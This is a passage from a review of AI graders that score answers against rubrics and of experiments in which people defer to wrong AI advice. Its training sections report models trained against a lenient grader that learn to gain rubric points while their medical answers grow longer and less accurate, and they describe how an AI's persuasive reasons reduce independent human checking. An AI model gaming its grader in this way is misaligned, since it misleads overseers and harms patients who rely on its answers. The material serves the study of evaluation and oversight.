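GPT-5's 92.6% agreement is per criterion, and a report has many criteria. If disagreements are independent, a 12-line report has about a 40% chance (0.926^12) of containing no disputed verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, the chance is about 11%. If disagreements cluster, as the halo effect suggests, more reports will have no disputes and the others will have several. In the extreme case, where all disagreements fall in as few reports as possible, nearly 93% of GPT-5's reports would have none.

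The false-pass column gives false passes as a share of all verdicts, but a reader looking at a pass needs to know what share of passes are false. The answers in this comparison came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which earned about 29% of the available points on a similar set of medical questions. If the reference panel passed 29% of criteria here too, about 14% of GPT-5's passes and 32% of GPT-4o-mini's were false. These estimates are rough, and the shares would be smaller if a better model had written the answers, because more of the passes would be correct.

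The reference is a panel of AI graders, so mistakes that all of them share don't show up as disagreements. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy on passes with the same measure on fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Earlier studies found that human experts disagree with each other at roughly the same level, so some of the shortfall reflects debatable criteria. Even so, the graders' agreement with the panel looks considerably better than their agreement with people.

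### Splitting the rubric and judging synthesis

Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria made AI graders less accurate. They compared graders on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. Giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline AI graders, rather than with graders using split criteria. A flat list of items sometimes helped with small models or with tasks that had many required points.

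Separate calls don't always reduce accuracy. On part of their expert-labelled medical data, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judging the same criteria all in one call and each in a separate call, and agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. RAND's method also broke the rubric into smaller pieces, which may be what reduces accuracy.

A grader's accuracy may also depend on what a criterion asks for. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, some written by people and others by AI systems. An AI grader, Qwen3-235B, then judged 500 of the comparisons. Its ranking of the competitors correlated with the researchers' ranking at 0.55 on how completely a review cited the relevant papers, and at 0.43 to 0.47 on support for claims, structure and research suggestions.

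This is only modest evidence that AI graders are better at checking what a text includes than at judging how well it fits together. The ranking had just ten competitors. On individual comparisons, the grader matched the researchers slightly more often on research suggestions (62%) than on citations (59%). The researchers agreed with each other on only 56% of comparisons about support for claims, which may be hard for anyone to judge consistently.

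The AI grader failed more clearly on the human-written reviews, which it ranked eighth of ten for overall usefulness and the researchers ranked first. It put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the researchers did, so a test using only AI-written work would have found little wrong with it. Comparing it with a second AI grader would not have given much warning either, because the two graders agreed on about 75% of comparisons of overall usefulness, while the first grader and the researchers agreed on 61%. Giving the grader examples of expert judgements raised its correlation with the researchers' overall ranking from 0.47 to 0.79.

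### Training a model against its grader

False passes become more common when a model trains on the grader's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 16 answers to each question, an AI grader scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader passes vague hints, training rewards the model for writing them.

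They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they examined the criteria that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. They counted a new pass as wrong only if all three frontier models on the panel rejected it, so the rate of wrong passes is conservative by the panel's standard.

With the weak grader, the share of new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine was about the same when Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These are still small models, and they trained each configuration only once, so the exact percentages may not carry over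 to the systems that leading companies train.

Part of the rise could be noise, because a grader sometimes passes a criterion it had previously failed even though the answer still doesn't meet it. These flips make up a larger share of new passes once real improvement slows. But noise alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader and physician-written rubrics, showed a similar pattern. They rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then slipped to 0.28 by step 450 while the model's training reports improved.

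Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with another family of small models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it on difficult HealthBench questions outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini's score on the test questions climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. If GPT-4o-mini had only been too lenient by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. Late in training, it was awarding about 98% of the available points on the training rubrics, so its reports there showed nearly every criterion as passed. On the test questions, GPT-4o-mini passed about 40% of all criteria while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected those same criteria.

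Mahmoud and colleagues also classified the reasons for 53,447 wrong passes from their four main training runs. The thyroid rubric from the first section can illustrate the three kinds they found:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion requires the patient to keep the medicine apart from both calcium and iron, the answer mentions only calcium, and the grader passes it.
- Treating something implied as stated (34.6%). The answer says to take the tablet first thing in the morning, and the grader infers that it should be on an empty stomach.
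- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The answer discusses blood tests in general, and the grader passes a criterion that requires a test in six to eight weeks.

The grading instructions explicitly required graders to fail a criterion with several parts if any part was missing, yet the largest single subtype of error, at 33%, was accepting one part and overlooking another. The weak grader made about seven times as many wrong passes as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds, and a reviewer could look for those kinds directly. A language model classified the errors, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the rough three-way split.

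### Better scores, worse answers

A strong grader reduced false passes but didn't guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. The same three frontier models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

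In the second comparison, they also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because the training rubrics mainly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of points earned rose from 28% to 43% on the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% on the second. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would have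 prevented the decline.

The rubric-free comparison wasn't neutral either, because its instructions told the graders to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that training had produced. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, where penalties and other checks for unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the training rubrics' questions.

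### Easy points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the same reversal to the usual formula, which adds up the points. An answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the loss with easy points elsewhere, which the paper calls compensation. Like Sadler's objection to adding up points, this explanation applies to high scores but not to all-pass reports.

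Before any training, the study tested what the grader rewarded by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a concrete item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice and still score well above the original if it also named a medical term.

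Training then changed a small model, Qwen3-4B, in the way these incentives suggest. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician criteria, which training had not used, assess whether the answer suits the patient's situation. Given only the sentence "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

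Length did not fully explain the decline, since cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physician-criteria score. Changing how points were awarded helped more. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave a group points only if every criterion in it passed, training lowered the physician-criteria score by about a third less. When they also gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, the score was 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Letting passed criteria make up for failed ones therefore seems to be part of the problem, but much of the decline remains, and the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues point to may account for some of it.

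The reversal did not occur in every field. Two AI graders compared answers without a rubric. On medical answers, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. On creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. On science answers, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a conclusion about science would depend almost entirely on the choice of grader.

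How far points on some criteria can make up for failures on others depends on a rubric's weights. Giving essential criteria more points should limit this, but Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria, which can make the problem worse. GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles, judged which criteria were essential, so human specialists might defend some of those weights.

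## Experiments on people given wrong automated advice

In the earlier calculation, whether an AI grader reduced errors depended on how far the reviewer's catch rate fell once the reviewer had a report to rely on. Experiments with other kinds of automated advice give some idea of how large that fall might be. Researchers give people an aid that is usually right, make it wrong on chosen cases, and count how often people notice.

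### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could be wrong.

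Skitka's report to NASA gives the average results.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the six unannounced events, while students without it noticed 97%. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions.

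The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain why they didn't check it enough. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). In a second experiment, 144 students made similar errors, and those working in pairs did no better than those working alone.

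Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. According to the abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. On these figures, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 points when it was wrong, averaged over its two kinds of mistake. If students had relied on it just as much, it would have stopped helping at an error rate of about 20%.

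### Workload and a good record

That assumption is doubtful, because people adjust how much they check an aid to their experience of it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on "complacency", which is checking an automated system too little. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A good record makes complacency worse, because each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, checking seems a little less worthwhile. People may therefore be checking least when a normally reliable aid fails.

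A reviewer who has other work waiting, and whose last 200 reports were fine, is in both situations. But time pressure may matter less than having another task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), their first estimate was on the correct side of 25% and their revised estimate was on the wrong side. Time pressure didn't change that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

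The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often the experts gave way when the AI was wrong. In another 29 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct their own mistakes.

### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

A 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes it among the main studies of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with an AI suggestion shown for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

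Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the automated suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice. The radiologists didn't read the mammograms without advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap arose because wrong advice made their readings worse and how much because correct advice made them better. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from this and similar studies a signal that needs confirming, partly because the studies are small or lack the right comparison.

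A newer simulation found that experience protected residents almost completely against wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (trainee radiologists) 15 invented cases. Each case was a written report of the patient's history and imaging findings, with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Each resident saw either a version of the case with a suitable estimate or one with a wrong estimate. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

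| Residents | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage (years 1 to 3) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4 and 5) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| All | 84.0% | 67.3% |

On cases that described a cancer, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents' median rating was 1 for the wrong estimates and 5 for the suitable ones. Early-stage residents' medians were 3 and 4, so they seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

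The errors in this simulation were easier for an experienced reader to spot than most, because half of the estimates were wrong and the wrong ones differed from the suitable ones by at least 33 percentage points. The residents also read the findings as text and didn't have to interpret any images. Their task was therefore more like reviewing an AI grader's report than reading a mammogram is, since the text contained the evidence against the AI for anyone who knew what it meant. With only ten residents in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

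### Doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language-model advice, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources as they wished. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but meant to be identifiable by a trained doctor.

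Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis of the doctors who received the advice was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

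These averages seem to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the fall on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the main score. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. This suggests that the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was larger still.

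In the Pakistani trial, as in the breast-imaging studies, the comparison group had correct AI advice. An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which used a diagnostic model rather than a chatbot, also measured how clinicians did without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reported that their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. Adding explanations made little difference. Comparing only the two models would have shown a gap of 14.2 points, but about a fifth of that gap was the loss of the standard model's help rather than harm from the biased one. If the split was similar in the Pakistani trial, most of the 14-point difference was real harm, but correct chatbot advice may have helped those doctors more than the standard model helped Jabbour's clinicians.

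*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Wrong advice can therefore leave people less accurate than no advice, although the size of the effect varies widely.

### When people don't follow the advice

Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better if they had deferred to it. Medical Economics reported that roughly 75% of studies on "algorithm aversion" find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest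 among highly trained experts.

Harm also looks much smaller in studies where the AI makes its own mistakes at its usual rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists did better with the AI more often than they did worse. They did worse in 32 readings, and in 12 of those they had adopted a wrong output. Those 12 readings are 10% of the model's errors, a rate far below those in the flight simulator and mammography experiments.

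MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, also found a net benefit. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, with no loss in specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared). The radiologists may still have followed some wrong suggestions, but the gains were larger than any resulting losses.

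The most direct evidence against automation bias from language models comes from a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. PreA asked about symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes with these reports and 4.4 minutes without them.

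To see whether doctors were adopting PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the doctors' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients. They used 876 notes, keeping a third for testing. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with how often it was right when it labelled a note as PreA, was 0.57. Random guessing by coin toss would score about the same, because two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients. The two groups of notes also didn't differ significantly in their numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

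This test could detect a consistent change across many notes, such as doctors pasting in PreA's wording or ordering an extra test for most patients. It is much worse at detecting occasional wrong diagnoses. Suppose PreA was wrong about 5% of patients and doctors adopted half of those mistakes. About 14 of the 576 PreA notes would contain a wrong diagnosis, and each would look like an ordinary note about a patient who really had that condition. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial can't show how often doctors would have caught one.

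A null result could also mean that the classifier was weak, and testing it on notes known to contain copying would help settle that. PreA's reports and the doctors' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining diagnoses were missing from the notes. The two could agree because both were right or because the doctor followed the report.

The trial also had doctors view the report on the patient's phone, to prevent them from copying it into their notes. They looked at it for an average of 15 seconds, then examined and questioned the patient themselves. A reviewer who approves an AI grader's report may have no similar step that forces them to look at the work.

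### From one recommendation to a table of verdicts

The aids in these experiments gave one recommendation at a time, such as a button to press or a likely diagnosis. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with their own and has reason to look again if the two differ. A column of passes gives the reader less to disagree with. In the thyroid example, the report contains no wrong statement that might make the pharmacist suspicious.

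The six events that the flight aid failed to announce are the closest match to that situation. The chatbot trial in Pakistan mainly tested whether doctors followed wrong advice. Sánchez also reviews a medical study of silent failures, an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. None of these experiments shows whether twelve passes are more persuasive than one, or whether a single absurd verdict among the twelve would make a reviewer more suspicious.

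Another difference is when people see the AI's opinion. Reviewers may well open the report before the work. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including doctors, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. But seeing it first doesn't necessarily make the outcome worse overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

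The experimenters also made the aids err often. The aid was wrong on 12% of events in the flight simulator, 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and half of the cases in both the breast-imaging simulation and the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial. Experiments with such high error rates exaggerate the total harm from an aid that is wrong 2% of the time. But they may understate how readily people follow any particular mistake, because people learn to check when errors are frequent. The flight simulator's 12% is close to the rate in the earlier hypothetical example, where 13% of all-pass answers contained a serious error.

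That example also gave the catch rate a reviewer needs for the grader and reviewer together to match the reviewer alone. The table below compares that rate with two experimental results. In Jabbour's study, clinicians' accuracy fell to 85% of its unaided level, and in the flight simulator, detection of unannounced events was 61% of the unaided level.

| Catch rate without a report | Catch rate needed with the report | After a fall like Jabbour's | After a fall like the flight simulator's |
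| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0% | 34% | 24% |
| 60% | 27% | 51% | 37% |
| 80% | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| 90% | 82% | 76% | 55% |

This comparison is rough, because diagnosing a patient and finding an error in an answer are different tasks, and a reviewer's catch rate may not fall in the same proportion. With either fall, adding the grader would still reduce errors for the 40% and 60% reviewers. For the 80% reviewer, it would reduce errors slightly after the smaller fall and increase them after the larger one. The 90% reviewer would let more errors through with the grader in both cases, since losing even a tenth of that catch rate would cancel the benefit.

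## Experiments on people given verdicts with reasons

Staff at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, check each application against five criteria, much as an AI grader judges an answer, and screen out any that fails one. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a 2024 field experiment in which GPT-4 gave a verdict on each criterion and people made the final decision. These people were more like reviewers with an AI grader's report than the participants in the flight simulator or mammography studies were.

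The five criteria were:

- The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
- The project has at least reached the prototype stage.
- It addresses the question the competition poses.
- It depends on technology.
- It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

MIT Solve's staff consider the first and last of these subjective, and the middle three objective.

GPT-4 judged each criterion in a separate prompt, which included one passing and one failing application from the year before. It gave about 200 words of reasons and a probability that the application met the criterion. The researchers counted any probability below 75% as a fail. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its applications. Of the 48 applications in the experiment, 20 passed all five criteria, 11 failed on an objective criterion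 and 17 failed on a subjective one.

The 48 applications were a random sample from 531 entries to a global health competition. The 228 screeners included 72 "experts", who had ties to MIT Solve as staff, reviewers or sponsors, and 156 students and recent graduates without such ties. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, which were no AI verdicts, the five verdicts alone, and the five verdicts with reasons. In total, they made 3,002 decisions. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without verdicts included some help from AI.

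A timer gave screeners two and a half minutes per application. Five sets of reasons at 200 words each would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so few screeners could have read all five, let alone compared them with the application. Time pressure may have raised agreement with the AI. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) describes other experiments in which a 30-second limit made people 12 percentage points less likely to correct a faulty AI, while small payments and immediate feedback made them 19 points more likely to correct it.

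### How far screeners followed the AI

Screeners who did not see GPT-4's verdicts reached the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% when they saw the verdicts alone and 75% when they also saw reasons. On average, reasons seem to add almost nothing, but the results differ greatly between kinds of verdict. The table shows how often screeners failed an application.

| GPT-4's report | Applications | No AI | Verdicts alone | Verdicts with reasons |
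| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on all five criteria | 20 | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

When GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion, screeners became 20.3 percentage points more likely to fail it if they saw only the verdicts, and 31.8 points more likely if they also saw the reasons. They also adopted GPT-4's type of objection, rejecting about 43% of these applications on subjective grounds when they saw reasons, compared with about 11% without AI. Rejections of the same applications on objective grounds hardly changed.

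Reasons had no such effect on objective failures, probably because a screener can check whether a project has a prototype but can't look up whether it is worth an outsider's time. If so, written reasons persuade people most on the points they are least able to check. In a rubric for medical answers, reasons would then be more persuasive about whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" than about whether it gives the correct dose. The finding rests on only 17 applications, though, and people without AI had disagreed with GPT-4 about most of them, which left plenty of room for persuasion.

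The top row matters most for false assurance, because it shows what people did with an all-pass report. On their own, they rejected 22% of these 20 applications. With the report, they rejected 12%, so nearly half of the objections disappeared. Whether the report included reasons made no difference. Nobody knows how many of the lost objections were right, and some were probably mistakes that GPT-4 helped to correct. If a reviewer's catch rate for real errors fell in the same proportion, the 60% reviewer from the earlier calculation would catch about 32% of the errors left in all-pass answers, slightly more than the 27% needed to match working alone. The 80% reviewer would catch about 42%, far below the 64% needed.

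On average, the AI influenced experts as much as everyone else. The one exception was that an all-pass report with reasons raised the experts' pass rate by only about 3 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the students and graduates. The less experienced group had been rejecting more of these applications to begin with, so their pass rate had more room to rise. One exception among several comparisons could also be chance. Still, the difference does resemble the gap between early-stage and advanced radiology residents.

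### Clicks and consistency

In three of the four sessions, Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a rough measure of how much a screener explored an application. Among applications that GPT-4 failed on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to fail them in all three conditions. This link was weakest in the condition with reasons, which means that GPT-4's verdict influenced heavy clickers less than light ones. Lane and colleagues report that screeners who clicked more in that condition were more likely to override GPT-4, but their regression supports only the weaker claim.

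For subjective failures, by contrast, more clicking went with more rejections, and this link was significantly stronger with verdicts alone than with no AI. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who see only a "fail" look through the application to find out what is wrong, while people given a reason don't need to. That is plausible, but the click data can't confirm it. The estimate for verdicts with reasons was in the same direction, and the two estimates were too close to show a difference. Lane and colleagues also didn't assign anyone to click more, so the people who did may just have been more careful or sceptical to start with.

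In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues attribute screeners' agreement with the AI to how persuasive its reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria. They suggest that screeners used a coherent story as a shortcut to a decision.

This is a problem for AI graders, because the halo effect can make a report consistent whether or not its verdicts are right. When every verdict is a pass, the verdicts are as consistent as they can be. But consistency in the experiment varied between applications and was not randomly assigned, so part of its apparent effect may come from clear-cut applications on which any two judges would agree.

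### Whether the decisions improved

Following the AI more often helps only if the AI tends to be right. To test this, Lane and colleagues had MIT Solve judges rate the 48 applications separately. If screeners choose well, the applications they pass should have higher ratings than those they fail. The next table shows that gap in rating points, calculated from the regression in the 2024 version.

| Judges' rating | No AI | Verdicts alone | Verdicts with reasons |
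| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

AI verdicts clearly helped. The gap was wider on every rating in both AI conditions, although the gain on impact in the condition with reasons could be due to chance. Lane and colleagues concluded in 2024 that verdicts without reasons led to the best decisions. The table supports that only weakly, because the two AI conditions differ by at most 0.07 points, and the condition with reasons did slightly better on feasibility.

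The 2025 version claims, more cautiously, that screeners made better decisions with AI verdicts than without AI, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons, and that adding reasons made screeners follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version that returns to a stronger conclusion, that verdicts alone improved decisions and verdicts with reasons did not. The standard in this version was an expert panel's judgement of whether an application should have gone forward. With reasons, screeners rejected substantially more of the applications that the panel would have advanced.

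That version introduces the term "productive override" for cases where a person spots a flawed recommendation and doesn't follow it. According to the passage Wright quotes, giving reasons made these overrides rarer by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

In all three versions, people given reasons complied more but made no better decisions than people given verdicts alone. The versions differ on whether a report with reasons is better than no report. The change of standard could explain this difference, because average ratings can improve slightly while yes-or-no decisions get worse. For an AI grader, comparing the two kinds of report is probably more useful, since the choice is usually about what to include in a report that will exist anyway.

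The harm in this experiment was also the opposite of false assurance. GPT-4 passed 42% of applications, while the screeners passed 68% on their own, so deferring to it mostly meant turning down good projects. Deferring to a strict grader would likewise lead a medical reviewer to reject some sound answers, but the danger with a lenient grader is approving bad ones. Lane and colleagues could not show that reasons make that second mistake more likely, because adding reasons to all-pass reports had no further effect, and the pass rate on those was already 88%.

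MIT Solve was satisfied enough to deploy a screening tool that, according to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". In *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, MIT Solve reports that the tool halved screening time on more than 2,900 applications in 2025 while maintaining quality. It also warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

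### Persuasive reasons in other experiments

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), people doing classification tasks relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them in prose, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the predictions alone. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

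SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers presented this as a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In their August 2026 revision, they reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they had tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere. The gap between 16.2% and 37.5% may be real, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate for AI graders.

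DHInsights reports a study in which physicians were not significantly more accurate with a language model's explanations than with the AI's prediction alone. But the explanations made their confidence match their accuracy better, so they were surer when right and more hesitant when wrong. Because false assurance is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, this result is important evidence against the idea that reasons produce it. The result may apply only to readers who, like physicians, know enough to judge an explanation.

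Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), offer one account of why results vary so much. They had 200 people classify prices with the help of an AI and randomly varied whether it showed which features had driven its estimate. Their main interest was in people who began with a correct judgement and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and that transparency had two opposing effects:

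- Directly, it went with fewer people giving up a correct judgement.
- Indirectly, it went with more people doing so, because they trusted the AI's competence more and felt that more of the responsibility lay with the AI.

The balance between the two could easily differ between settings. In the flight simulator too, people who felt less responsible made more errors. Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility, so any effect of explanations through trust or responsibility is less certain than an effect shown by experiment. Their explanations also showed the influence of particular features rather than giving reasons in fluent prose, as a language model does.

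People can repeat an AI's reasons as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a programme. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

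Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error. Every participant heard the agent's arguments, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the suggestion alone. It does give reason to doubt a common safeguard, in which organisations ask reviewers to write a sentence explaining their approval, hoping to confirm that they examined the work. A reviewer who has read the grader's reasons can write a convincing sentence without opening the answer.

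### Reasons that make checking cheaper

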